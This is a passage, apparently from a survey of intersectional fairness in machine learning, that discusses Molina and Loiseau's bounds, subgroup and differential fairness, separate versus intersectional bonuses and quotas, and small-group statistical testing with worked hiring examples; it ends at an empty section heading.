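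A prediction with more than two outcomes can depend on two group attributes even if the attributes are independent both before and after the prediction is known. In an example from *Separable and transitive graphoids* (2013), a third variable records the results of two fair coin tosses. The tosses are independent and remain so once the record is known, yet the record depends on both. *Qualitative Evaluation of Associations by the Transitivity of the Association Signs* (2014) reproduces a 1963 example in which three outcomes are enough. A classifier that followed the coin example would assign a different outcome to each intersection of groups, which is nearly as unfair as a classifier can be.

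Another option is to measure unfairness for only one outcome. In an appendix, Molina and Loiseau show that if only acceptance matters, u* is exactly the sum of the marginal unfairnesses when the attributes are independent both in the population and among accepted people. The covariance argument does not rule this out, because memberships can depend on each other in any way among the rejected. Nor does it rule out Diana and Tolbert's assumptions, which concern only positive examples. But the result does not cover rejection rates, which can be far more unequal. If a lender approves 98% of one intersection and 96% of another, the approval rates are almost the same, but the second intersection is refused twice as often.

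### Total correlation

The exact conditions are rarely true, so it matters how badly they fail. Molina and Loiseau measure this with total correlation, which the physicist Satosi Watanabe introduced in 1960. For each person, they divide the actual share of the population in that person's intersection by the share the product rule predicts. The total correlation, C(A), is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the whole population. It is zero if the attributes are independent and positive otherwise. The conditional version, C(A | Ŷ), makes the same comparison among people who received the same prediction Ŷ.

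For the 1,000 job applicants, the total correlation of race and sex is zero. Among the 500 people whom the employer accepted, it is not:

| Accepted applicants | Actual share | Share under the product rule |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 36% | 40% |
| White women | 44% | 40% |
| Black men | 14% | 10% |
| Black women | 6% | 10% |

The conditional total correlation looks negligible, at about 0.02 among both accepted and rejected applicants, even though the employer accepted Black men at more than twice the rate of Black women. Total correlation averages over people, and four-fifths of the accepted people are white applicants, whose shares are close to the prediction. A low total correlation is therefore poor evidence that independence is a safe assumption for small intersections.

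Molina and Loiseau's bounds depend more on how much the log ratio varies from person to person than on its average. They write σ for the log ratio's standard deviation in the population and σ_y for its standard deviation conditional on the prediction. For the job applicants, σ is 0 and σ_y is about 0.20.

### Probable intersectional fairness

A standard deviation cannot limit what happens in an arbitrarily small intersection, so Molina and Loiseau also relax the definition of fairness. They draw a prediction at random, in proportion to how often the classifier makes it, and then draw two people at random from those who received it. U is the log ratio between the rates at which the two people's intersections receive that prediction. A classifier is (ε, δ)-probably intersectionally fair if U exceeds ε with probability at most δ. When δ is zero, the smallest ε that meets this condition is u*.

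They argue that a company should not have to give up accuracy to guarantee fairness for groups it will almost never serve. They also argue that an algorithm that discriminates against one person in a thousand is fair "to an extent". The relaxed measure also stays finite for continuous attributes such as age or income, where u* can easily be infinite.

This is a large concession for a measure of intersectional fairness, which is meant to protect small groups. Comparisons between a Black man and a Black woman make up less than 2% of all comparisons among the job applicants. With δ at 0.1, the measure leaves them out, and the unfairness ratio falls from 2.33 to 1.56. Lowering δ to 0.01 brings them back and returns the ratio to 2.33, but a smaller δ also weakens the bounds.

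### Theorem 3.2

The main theorem states that, for any δ above zero, a classifier is (ε, δ)-probably intersectionally fair with

ε = M + 2√2 × s* / √δ.

M is the sum of marginal unfairnesses from Proposition 3.1. The other term is an allowance for dependence, in which

s* = (σ^(2/3) + σ_y^(2/3))^(3/2).

If the attributes satisfy both independence conditions, s* is zero and the bound reduces to the sum. By the covariance argument, s* cannot be zero when two attributes are related to a binary prediction, so in most cases of interest the bound includes some allowance for dependence.

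The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its average. The inequality holds whatever the shape of the distribution, so the allowance it gives is wide. The allowance is about nine times s* when δ is 0.1 and about 28 times s* when δ is 0.01.

The theorem includes a second bound with half the allowance for dependence. It replaces the highest acceptance rate with 1, the maximum possible, so only the lowest rate needs an allowance. It also includes a correction, γ = C(A) − C(A | Ŷ), for the change in total correlation once the prediction is known. In an appendix, Molina and Loiseau derive a third bound from Chernoff inequalities, which is usually tighter but requires quantities that are harder to estimate.

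For the job applicants with δ at 0.1, M is zero and s* is about 0.20, so the first bound is 1.77. This guarantees that at most a tenth of comparisons have a ratio above 5.9, and the second bound lowers that limit to 4.7. The true figure is 1.56, and the worst comparison has a ratio of only 2.33. The bounds are correct, and they show an auditor that there may be unfairness even when marginal unfairness is zero. But an employer who treated Black women far worse could get the same guarantee.

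The bounds are useful mainly because the quantities in them are easier to estimate than u*. An empty intersection adds nothing to an average, so s* always has a value and the analyst does not need to add a constant to the counts. Molina and Loiseau show that the error shrinks as the whole sample grows, rather than depending on the number of people in each intersection. The number of possible intersections still matters, because one term in their proof grows with that number divided by the sample size. This term is not small when 2,000 people are spread over the 1,024 intersections of ten attributes.

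### Merging attributes into blocks

Proposition 3.1 also applies to blocks of attributes. An analyst who knows that race and postal code are correlated can treat them as one attribute, with a value for each combination, and assume independence only between this block and the others. Bigger blocks capture more of the interactions but require more data. Eight binary attributes have 256 intersections, but if the analyst sorts them into four pairs, only 16 acceptance rates have to be estimated, four for each pair. If all eight are in one block, the analyst is estimating u* directly.

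Checking every possible arrangement would take too long, so Molina and Loiseau use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available move at each step:

1. Put each attribute in its own block.
2. Find every pair of blocks that the data can support merging. Each combination of values in the merged block must occur with each prediction, and the analyst can require more than a minimum number of cases, τ.
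3. Merge the pair that gives the smallest s*.
4. Repeat until no supported merge is left.

In a large enough sample every combination appears, so the algorithm eventually merges everything and its estimate converges to u*. Merging never increases total correlation, but it can increase s*, which depends on variances. In the experiments, s* usually fell.

By the same covariance argument, blocks can meet the independence conditions exactly for a binary prediction only if a single block contains every attribute related to the prediction. Also, if an attribute has a rare value, such as membership in a small ethnic minority, some of its combinations with other attributes will probably be missing from the sample, and the attribute will tend to stay in a block of its own. The estimate then assumes independence for the groups on which the analyst has the least data.

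### Tests on census and synthetic data

Molina and Loiseau tested their methods on 2,458,285 records from the 1990 US Census. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict poverty, and adjusted it to make each prediction about equally often. Some intersections of the full list of attributes did not occur with both predictions, so u* was undefined. They therefore found about 100 sets of eight attributes that the data covered completely, and picked 12 with a range of values of u* and s*. The attributes included sex, being Hispanic and not speaking English at home. They treated the full dataset as the truth and drew repeated samples of 100 to 2,000 people to test how well each method worked with scarce data.

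The simple sum of marginal unfairnesses, which makes no allowance for dependence, was reasonably close to u* on average. The bounds were much too high. Merging attributes tightened them, and the second and third were usually better than the first, but all remained far from the true values.

In small samples, the usual method of adding a constant to each count estimated u* poorly. With 2,000 people, its estimates hardly changed between datasets with very different true values, so they mostly reflected the constant. The greedy algorithm's estimates were more accurate and followed the true values more closely. The simple sum also converged quickly as samples grew, but its limit need not equal u*.

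The census results are encouraging but narrow. All 12 sets of attributes come from one census and one kind of classifier, so they are not 12 separate tests. Molina and Loiseau could also use only sets in which every intersection was large enough to appear with both predictions, so they could not check the method on the rarest intersections, where an auditor would need it most.

In Molina and Loiseau's synthetic data, the sum of the marginal unfairnesses was close to zero however unequally the classifier treated the intersections. They generated 12 random joint distributions of ten binary attributes and a prediction. Each value of an attribute covers 512 intersections, and the average of that many random acceptance rates is close to one-half, so the marginal rates barely differed. They left the sum out of their plots of these data because it carried no information. Real classifiers are unlikely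 to treat intersections at random, so this is close to a worst case. Still, an auditor who has only marginal rates cannot tell whether a small sum comes from a fair classifier or from one that treats intersections unequally.

Molina and Loiseau conclude that their approximations work reasonably well with many attributes, but that their bounds "are not very effective" and mainly help explain how marginal and intersectional fairness are related. They advise against using either when there is enough data to estimate u* directly, for instance at least one person in each intersection. One person per intersection seems too few, because they also find that the direct estimate mostly reflects the added constant when intersections are small.

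### Later uses of the theory

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the bounds as "computable certificates" that scale to many attributes. However, bounds as loose as those in the census experiments would rarely help an auditor decide whether to approve a classifier. Other recent papers neither tighten the bounds nor test them again. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) cites Molina and Loiseau on scarce data, but handles this by guaranteeing fairness only for intersections with enough people in the sample.

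Some researchers still use information theory but no longer rely on marginal rates. *MIFair* (2026) measures unfairness by the mutual information between the prediction and all the attributes together, which is zero only if the prediction is independent of the whole combination. Molina and Loiseau's correction γ is the difference between the sum of the single-attribute mutual informations and this joint one. For the job applicants, the decision has zero mutual information with race and with sex separately, but about 0.02 with the two together. A training method that penalised the joint figure would therefore detect a problem that separate penalties would miss. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) likewise penalises dependence between the prediction and any subset of the attributes taken jointly. Neither approach needs the attributes to be independent, but both have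 to estimate joint distributions from whatever data are available for the intersections.

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) starts at the last stage of the greedy algorithm, with all the attributes combined into one that has a value for each intersection. It then derives the most accurate fair classifier without assuming independence. The result assumes the true probabilities are known, so scarce data remain a problem for anyone who has to estimate them.

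Researchers can also measure each intersection directly and report how uncertain the result is. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) use a standard significance test for large intersections and a Bayesian one for small ones. They calculate that if a classifier rejects 30% of people overall, it must reject at least six members of a ten-person intersection before the test detects a disadvantage. If the classifier rejects 90% overall, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in any intersection of fewer than 35 people, even if all of them are rejected.

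*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns these tests into a score that counts only the part of a disparity that sampling noise cannot explain. If a group's acceptance rate is 20 points too low and the confidence interval runs from 5 to 35 points, the score is 5. If the interval includes zero, the score is 0. This keeps a training program from sacrificing accuracy to correct random variation. But an intersectional group of ten people with five rejections, in a population with an overall rejection rate of 30%, would also score 0 at the usual significance level, even if the classifier was biased against it. The Black women in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter* faced the same problem when the court declined to infer discrimination from a shortfall of two promotions.

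## Treating each intersection as a group of its own

An analyst who measures each intersection directly doesn't have to assume anything about how memberships are related. Black women have their own acceptance rate in an audit and, if the employer practises affirmative action, their own target in the hiring plan. But the list of groups becomes much longer, and many of the groups are tiny. Two well-known definitions of intersectional fairness differ mainly in how much weight they give to these tiny groups.

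### Subgroup fairness

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) opens with a more extreme version of the earlier hiring table. In a population with four intersections of equal size, the classifier accepts only Black men and white women, and accepts all of them, yet it passes any check on race or gender alone.

Their remedy, subgroup fairness, sets one limit γ for every group g on a long list:

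(g's share of the population) × | g's acceptance rate − the overall acceptance rate | ≤ γ.

The list of groups can contain every intersection, or even every group that a linear formula over the protected attributes can define, but it cannot contain every possible set of people, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies.

The first factor lets the definition allow larger disparities for smaller groups. Among the 1,000 job applicants in the earlier table, Black women are 10% of the pool and fall 20 points below the overall rate, which gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. White men are 40% of the pool and fall 5 points below it, which also gives 0.02. The two shortfalls therefore count equally, and the employer passes with γ at 0.02.

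Kearns and colleagues have a statistical reason for the weighting. A group's share multiplied by its acceptance rate is the share of the sample that is both in the group and accepted, which an analyst can estimate accurately even if the group is tiny. The sample needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, although the number of intersections doubles with each added attribute. Without the weighting, the analyst would need enough people in every intersection to estimate its acceptance rate.

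Finding the worst-treated group is still computationally hard. If a classifier mistreats a group, membership in that group helps to predict the classifier's decisions, so searching for the group amounts to learning a prediction rule from the protected attributes. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to a learning problem known to be intractable in the worst case, even for simple combinations of attributes. The equivalence is also useful in practice because ordinary learning methods often do well on problems of this kind. In their training method, a "Learner" proposes a classifier, an "Auditor" looks for the group it treats worst, and the Learner adjusts the classifier. On a dataset about crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes, the method approximately equalised false positive rates across a very large class of groups while keeping the classifier useful.

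### Differential fairness

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object to the weighting by group size because intersectional fairness is supposed to protect minorities. Their alternative, differential fairness, ignores size. For every outcome, the ratio of the outcome's rates in any two intersections must lie between e^−ε and e^ε. The smallest such ε equals Molina and Loiseau's u*.

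The idea of using a ratio comes from the 80% rule in American employment law, which counts a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's as evidence of adverse impact. The four-fifths threshold corresponds to an ε of about 0.22. The employer in the earlier table has an ε of 0.85 and fails by a wide margin.

Equal rates are a sensible target only if the intersections would do about equally well without past injustice, an assumption Foulds and colleagues make openly. They argue that differences in measured merit often result from poverty, racism and other unfair conditions, so reproducing those differences accurately does not make a classifier fair. When a difference in rates has a legitimate explanation, such as the department that students chose to apply to, they offer a version of their criterion that compares intersections within each department.

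In their experiments, enforcing the definition lowered accuracy only slightly, but it did not always reduce the disparity between intersections by much. On census data, training to the 80% rule lowered accuracy in predicting income from 83.9% to 82.3%. The worst ratio between intersections fell from 5.2 to 1.5 in the model's predicted probabilities, but only from 8.3 to 5.3 in its yes-or-no decisions. The results were better on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, where the strictest setting lowered the ratio for decisions from 2.5 to 1.2 and accuracy from 70.0% to 68.6%.

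### Fairness carries up but not down

If a classifier is differentially fair across all intersections with a given ε, it is also differentially fair with the same ε across any single attribute or smaller set of attributes. Foulds and colleagues prove this from the fact that a group's rate is an average of the rates of the intersections inside it. The rate for all women lies between the rates for the best-treated and worst-treated groups of women, so the gap between women and men cannot exceed the largest gap between intersections. Yang and colleagues had shown the same for exactly equal rates.

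The argument doesn't run in reverse, as the hiring table showed. Foulds and colleagues give another example, a university's admissions, with figures adapted from a medical study:

| | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) | 315 of 357 (88%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 247 of 343 (72%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) | 562 of 700 (80%) |

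The university admits gender A at a higher rate within each race but gender B at a higher rate overall, because most applicants of gender B belong to the favoured race. This is Simpson's paradox. The value of ε is 0.23 for gender, 0.87 for race and 1.51 for the intersections.

Adding the two single-attribute values, as Molina and Loiseau's formula does under independence, gives only 1.10. From the totals, an auditor would also wrongly conclude that applicants of race 2 and gender A fare worst. The university rejects 27% of them, but 31% of applicants of race 2 and gender B.

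Under subgroup fairness, meeting the limit for every intersection doesn't guarantee meeting it for the larger groups they make up. The size-weighted gap for all women is the sum of the size-weighted gaps for each intersection of women, so several gaps that are each just within the limit can add up to one that exceeds it. An auditor who uses subgroup fairness therefore has to check women as a whole, as well as Black women, white women and so on.

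### Separate bonuses for race and sex

A policy can treat each attribute separately even when its effects are measured at intersections. An employer could set a bonus for women and a bonus for Black applicants, then check how Black women fare. Carvalho, Pradelski and Williams prove in *Affirmative Action with Multidimensional Identities* (*Management Science*, 2025) that such a policy can almost never give every intersection its proportional share.

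In this model, every applicant has a score, and score distributions can differ between intersections. The decision maker adjusts each score according to the applicant's identity and accepts everyone above a cutoff set to fill the available places. A policy is non-intersectional if the adjustment for an intersection is just the single-attribute adjustments applied one after the other. For example, if women get a points and Black applicants get b points, Black women must get a + b. The adjustments can also multiply scores or follow a more complicated rule, as long as their order doesn't matter.

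The proof of their Theorem 1 is easiest to follow with additive bonuses and room for half the applicants. For each intersection, take the score that exactly half its members exceed, and call it the group's middle score. Proportional representation requires each intersection to have an acceptance rate of one-half, so every adjusted middle score has to equal the cutoff. That fixes the whole policy:

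1. White men get no bonus, so the cutoff must be their middle score.
2. White women need a bonus that lifts their middle score to the cutoff, which determines a.
3. Black men need the same, which determines b.
4. Black women get a + b whether or not it is the bonus they need.

The last step works only if the racial gap in middle scores is the same among women as among men. Carvalho and colleagues show that this condition fails "generically". When the two gaps match, an arbitrarily small change to the distributions can make them differ, but when they differ, no sufficiently small change makes them equal. The result also holds for targets other than proportional representation, and for policies that treat all but one of the intersections separately.

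"Generically" rules out only an exact match, which nobody would expect of real data anyway, so the word has limited significance for policy. Carvalho and colleagues also prove that no choice of separate adjustments can reduce the shortfall to zero, but it can still be very small. If the racial gap is 10 points among men and 11 among women, two separate bonuses will do nearly as well as four. Data are needed to determine how far real disadvantages depart from a simple rule.

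### Independence of score gaps

Proposition 1 gives the exact condition under which separate adjustments succeed. The adjustment needed to close the racial gap must be the same among women as among men. Carvalho and colleagues call this "independence across identity dimensions", which is easy to confuse with membership independence. The condition is separable disadvantage applied to the scores at the margin of acceptance.

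The condition does not depend on how many people are in each intersection, provided that none is empty. Separate bonuses can therefore succeed or fail whether race and sex are independent or closely related in the population. An employer who wanted to justify separate bonuses would have to compare scores, because census counts would not show whether the condition holds.

In one of the paper's examples, a tenth of the applicants are Black and half of each race are women, so 5% are Black women, as the product rule requires. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every intersection, but the averages differ, and half the applicants can be accepted. Carvalho and colleagues choose a bonus of 0.925 for women and 0.375 for Black applicants. With these bonuses, 50% of those accepted are women and 10% are Black.

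| | Average score | Accepted with no policy | Accepted with separate bonuses | Bonus received | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1 | 71% | 52% | 0 | 0 |
| White women | 0 | 32% | 49% | 0.925 | 1 |
| Black men | 0.25 | 42% | 37% | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Black women | 0 | 32% | 63% | 1.3 | 1 |

Black men end up worse off even though they receive a bonus. Their scores rise by 0.375, but the bonuses raise so many women's scores that the cutoff rises by about 0.50. Black men make up 5% of applicants, and their share of those accepted falls from 4.2% to 3.7%. A committee that looked only at the totals for race and sex would miss this, because those totals match the applicant pool exactly.

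The trouble is that the racial score gap is 0.75 among men and zero among women, so no single bonus for being Black can suit both. The intersectional policy in the last column of the table would bring every acceptance rate to exactly 50%. The employer could get the same result by accepting the top half of each intersection, without calculating any bonuses.

Carvalho and colleagues write in their abstract that separate policies "often" make under-representation worse. They prove that this can happen and give examples, but they do not measure how often it does. They also acknowledge that other examples would look quite different, including ones in which Black women face a double disadvantage.

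An extension addresses the objection that scores are not fixed, since people might respond to the policy by acquiring more skills. In it, applicants decide whether to invest in training based on how likely they are to benefit. Separate subsidies for each attribute still fail generically, and a subsidy for each intersection still works.

### The Dutch parliament

Separate bonuses sometimes cannot make every group's representation more proportional. In the Dutch parliament of 2013, white men and minority women were over-represented, while white women and minority men were under-represented (Celis and co-authors, 2014, cited by Carvalho and colleagues). Carvalho and colleagues prove that no non-intersectional policy can bring all four groups closer to their population shares from such a starting point.

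White men get no bonus, so their share falls only if the cutoff rises. White women and minority men then need bonuses larger than that rise for their shares to grow. Minority women receive both bonuses, so their scores move further above the cutoff and they become even more over-represented.

Celis and co-authors studied how parties in Belgium and the Netherlands chose candidates and found more minority women than minority men. They attributed this to party leaders who wanted to meet goals for women and for minorities at once. This pattern may therefore come from treating the two attributes separately, although parliaments do not select members by score. In a summary for CEPR, a research network for economists, Carvalho and colleagues point out that choosing a minority woman counts towards both goals. They add that an intersectional policy would need data on each intersection, which organisations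 often do not have.

### Separate quotas under multiplicative bias

Quotas make this kind of double counting explicit. In *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022) study a decision maker who underestimates some candidates and must choose at least a given number from each group. The Rooney Rule, for example, requires employers to interview at least one candidate from an under-represented group.

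Each candidate has a true value to the employer. The decision maker sees this value multiplied by β₁ if the candidate belongs to the first disadvantaged group, by β₂ if they belong to the second, and by both factors if they belong to both groups. The harms therefore multiply exactly, as they did at the firm with two biased screeners. Mehrotra and colleagues measure a policy by its utility ratio, which is the total true value of the people selected divided by the total an unbiased decision maker would have obtained, averaged over random pools of candidates.

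Earlier work had shown that with only one disadvantaged group, a suitable quota can bring this ratio arbitrarily close to 1 as the number of candidates grows. Theorem 3.1 shows that with two overlapping groups, no pair of separate quotas can do this. This result holds when true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, both groups face some bias, no intersection is too small, and the employer doesn't select almost everyone or almost no one. Theorem 3.2 shows that a quota for each intersection can bring the ratio arbitrarily close to 1. These quotas are close to proportional, with a little extra for small intersections, where the number of top candidates varies more by chance.

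With four equal intersections and half the candidates selected, the loss that the proof of Theorem 3.1 guarantees is very small, never more than 0.17%, however strong the bias. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore also study extreme bias, and prove that as β₁ and β₂ approach zero, the ratio under the best separate quotas is at most 8/9. Membership is again exactly independent, since the four intersections are equal in size, but separate quotas still cause a loss.

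A new calculation uses a large pool with the same proportions, with 250 candidates in each intersection and 500 places. The quotas require at least 250 women and at least 250 Black people. Under extreme bias, the decision maker selects all 250 white men and meets both quotas with all 250 Black women. White women and Black men get no places, and the utility ratio is only 2/3. If the quotas are lowered to a third of the places for each group, the decision maker still takes every white man but only a third of each of the other intersections, and the ratio rises to 8/9.

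Milder bias harms the employer much less. If β₁ and β₂ are both one-half, the proportional quotas lead to acceptance rates of 56% for white men and Black women and 44% for white women and Black men, but the utility ratio is still 99.6%. The people selected and rejected near the margin are almost equally good, so swapping them barely reduces the employer's utility. This weakens the argument that intersectional quotas are in the employer's own interest, though a gap of 11 percentage points still matters a lot to the candidates.

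Mehrotra and colleagues make an independence assumption of their own. They draw every candidate's true value independently from the same distribution, so true ability doesn't depend on group membership and a near-proportional selection is best. If poor schooling had lowered some candidates' actual skills, proportional quotas would reduce the utility that Mehrotra and colleagues measure, even if there were good reasons of justice to adopt them. Carvalho and colleagues allow scores to differ for any reason, but they assume proportional representation as the goal rather than deriving it.

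### Why bonuses can succeed where quotas fail

Mehrotra and colleagues' case is one of the exceptions to Carvalho and colleagues' theorem. Dividing every woman's perceived score by β₁ and every Black candidate's by β₂ restores the true values for all four intersections. This policy is non-intersectional because Black women receive only the two corrections that apply to women and to Black candidates.

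Separate quotas fail in the same setting because they only control totals. Suppose the decision maker has selected a proportional number from each intersection, so that the weakest person selected from each has the same true value x. Now let the decision maker drop a white woman and a Black man and take a white man and a Black woman, all with a true value of about x. The numbers of women and of Black people stay the same, so the quotas do not forbid the swap. The perceived gain is

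x + β₁β₂x − β₁x − β₂x = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)x,

which is positive whenever both groups face bias. The decision maker keeps making such swaps until the best white women and Black men left out look too good to pass over.

The perceived gain would be zero if the biases were additive, for example if the decision maker took 10 points off for being a woman, 20 for being Black and 30 for being both. Theorem 3.4 extends the result to other forms of bias and other distributions. Separate quotas fall short whenever the biases are not additive at the cutoff. When the biases are additive there, suitable separate quotas recover almost all the utility. A score adjustment is more flexible because the analyst can choose the rule, but the rule must match the bias. Additive bonuses, for example, would fail under multiplicative bias.

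Score adjustments also require the analyst to know how large each bias is. To set a quota for each intersection, the analyst needs to know only how many candidates are in it, and the quota works for any form of bias as long as the decision maker still ranks people correctly within each intersection. An employer that cannot measure its own bias might reasonably prefer quotas.

### Groups too small to judge

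All of this assumes that every intersection has enough people in it. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* how quickly this assumption fails as attributes are added. Three yes-or-no attributes, a gender variable with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities produce 2,592 intersections, even without age.

They argue that a good measure should not set a lower standard for disadvantaged groups, should apply one idea of fairness consistently, and should not reward people for collecting less data. Probable intersectional fairness, Molina and Loiseau's relaxed definition, fails the second requirement because it allows severe discrimination against a small enough number of people. Subgroup fairness can fail the first. With a limit of 0.01, even a gap of 100 percentage points would pass for a group that makes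 up less than 1% of the population.

Himmelreich and colleagues also think subgroup fairness discourages data collection. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall but 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The group's accuracy gap, weighted by its share of the data, is 0.007. If the developer collects more data on the group until its share is 20%, the weighted gap rises to 0.14, although the model treats nobody worse than before. This objection is less serious than the first, because an auditor could weight each group by its share of the real population, which doesn't change when the developer collects more data.

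They propose asking whether a model works well enough for every group, say with 70% accuracy, while accounting for uncertainty. In the optimist's test, the default is that the model is good enough, and it fails only if the top of some group's confidence interval is below the standard. In the pessimist's test, the default is that the model is not good enough, and it passes only if the bottom of every group's interval is above the standard.

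The two tests disagree most about small groups. If a model is right about five people in a group of ten, the interval runs from 24% to 76%, so the group passes the optimist's test at a standard of 70%. With eight correct, the interval starts at 59%, so the group fails the pessimist's test at the same standard. Neither result is strong evidence about the model. The simple formula behind the intervals is also unreliable for very small groups. It gives no uncertainty when every prediction is correct, so a group of one person whom the model got right would pass the pessimist's test at any standard below 100%.

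The optimist's test gives developers a reason to avoid collecting data that might expose a problem. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this incentive by training models on growing samples of 18 benchmark datasets. Both scores tended to rise with more data, mostly because the models improved, so the incentive did not show up in practice.

### Tests that adapt to group size

Ferrara and colleagues keep equality as the standard. They count the accepted and rejected people inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a Wald test, which relies on the bell-curve approximation for large samples. Otherwise they use a Bayesian test, which starts with a flat prior that favours no particular rates and updates it with the counts. They then simulate thousands of plausible values for the gap between the group and everyone else, and report a violation if the central 95%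 of these values excludes zero.

They compared the adaptive test with a fixed rule that flags any gap of more than 10 percentage points, using 20 random splits of the COMPAS and census data. For one small group of defendants, the fixed rule reported a violation in about half the splits, so its result depended on chance. The adaptive test found no significant violation in any split. For one large group in the census data, the fixed rule missed a gap of less than 10 points that the adaptive test could distinguish from zero. They also found that no single limit on the size-weighted gap used in subgroup fairness could separate the groups with significant disparities from the rest.

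Consistently finding "no significant violation" is still not evidence of equal treatment, as their own calculations for ten-person groups showed. At the usual 5% level, an auditor who tested 2,592 groups could also expect up to about 130 false alarms from a perfectly fair classifier. A stricter level would reduce that number but make violations against small groups even harder to detect.

Methods from 2026 make the search more efficient but do not remove this limit. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) use an exact solver to find the worst-treated intersection without listing every one. They measure harm with the size-weighted gap because it remains reliable when data are scarce, but they concede that some groups have too few people for any reliable evaluation. *MIFair* measures dependence in small batches of training data, so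 each batch must include enough people from every intersection. In one of its image datasets, the largest group of women is hundreds of times the size of the smallest.

An auditor can collect more data on such groups, if there are more people to find. The alternative is to pool information across intersections, using data on other women and other Black people to help estimate the result for Black women. Pooling brings back some assumption about how the groups are related.

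## Models that let groups overlap and interact

An analyst can estimate how a small intersection fares by using data from larger groups that share some of its memberships. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) suggests that a program could learn about Black women partly from data on Black men, though only in very specific circumstances. The usual tool is a regression that predicts each intersection's rate from its memberships, then allows the rate to differ from the prediction.

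These regressions assume neither membership independence nor conditional independence. They take each person's combination of memberships as given and estimate the outcome for that combination, so race and postal code can be closely related. A close relation makes the estimates less precise, however. If nearly everyone in a postal code is Black, only the few exceptions show whether race or neighbourhood makes the difference. The regressions still assume separable disadvantage, but as a starting point instead of a fixed rule.

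### Main effects with penalised interactions

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, test their method on hospital patients with diabetes. In a sample of 5,000 patients, 2,689 are women and 620 are women over 80, but only 6 are Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 intersections of race, age and gender have fewer than 25 patients. Herlihy and colleagues want to know how a program that refers patients for extra care treats patients in each intersection.

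Their model adds up an overall level, one term for each of the patient's three attributes (the main effects) and one term for the patient's exact intersection. It can also include medical explanations, such as the number of earlier hospital visits. They choose the terms that minimise

sum over intersections of (estimated rate − observed rate)² / (sampling variance) + λ × (sum of the sizes of all the terms).

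The first part measures how well the estimates fit, giving larger intersections more weight because their rates are less noisy. The second part is a penalty known as the lasso, which discourages interactions relative to main effects. Suppose women's referral rate is 5 percentage points below men's in every combination of race and age. A single gender term of 0.05 can describe this, whereas separate terms for all 16 intersections of women would incur 16 times the penalty. The model therefore uses intersection terms mainly where the main effects fit badly and there is enough data for the better fit to outweigh the penalty.

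The estimates equal the observed rates when λ is zero and are the same for every intersection when λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues pick a value in between by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest. Because every intersection has its own term, the estimates approach the true rates as all the intersections grow, even if disadvantage is not separable.

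The evaluation treated results from all 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth and drew 20 samples of 5,000. Structured regression was much more accurate than calculating each intersection's rate separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the truth about as often as they should. But two older methods, which pull every rate towards one overall average, did almost as well. On these data, most of the improvement came from pulling noisy rates towards estimates based on more data, and the additive structure contributed less.

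A successor method, *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024), replaces the single penalty with a separate allowance for each kind of effect. Three attributes require eight allowances: one for the overall level, three for single attributes, three for pairs and one for the full intersection. A formula that estimates the method's error from the full dataset is used to set them, so the analyst doesn't have to hold back scarce data for checking. SureMap was more accurate than structured regression on the diabetes patients and on a census task, with the largest gains for small groups.

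Khodak and colleagues also tested which effects were worth including when estimating the error rates of a program that predicts income. The program was trained on Californian census data and evaluated elsewhere in the United States. Adding effects for single attributes made the estimates much more accurate, but adding effects for pairs of attributes made them slightly worse. An additive prediction was therefore a good starting point here, though this might not hold for other outcomes.

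When several organisations use the same program, the method can combine their group averages without sharing individual records. This roughly halved the error for a typical state compared with counting, and it helped in all but two of the 50 states and territories. Khodak and colleagues warn that such estimates are biased towards less disparity, which can make a program look fairer than it is, so they advise auditors to examine the confidence intervals as well.

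### Testing for an interaction

An analyst can also test whether adding interactions improves a model's fit. Herlihy and colleagues did this with speech recognition systems from five companies, using 4,282 audio snippets from Black and white speakers. When they treated the snippets as independent observations, the test strongly supported an interaction between race and gender. But the snippets came from only 105 people, and snippets from the same person tend to be similar. When they first averaged each speaker's error rates, race and gender both still mattered, but the evidence for an interaction disappeared. They conclude that the harms appear additive in these data, but that an interaction may still exist.

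Interactions are harder to detect than main effects. With four intersections of equal size, a main effect is the difference between the averages of two halves of the sample. An interaction is the difference between the racial gap among women and the racial gap among men, so it depends on four averages, each taken over only a quarter of the sample. Its standard error is twice as large, and detecting it takes about four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size. If a test finds main effects but no interaction, the sample may be too small to detect one.

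The test can also detect an interaction that doesn't exist. Herlihy and colleagues built four artificial datasets with known patterns. In one, the outcome depended only on how many diagnoses patients had, yet the test found a highly significant interaction between age and race. It was right about the interaction in the other three.

### One intersection with eight people

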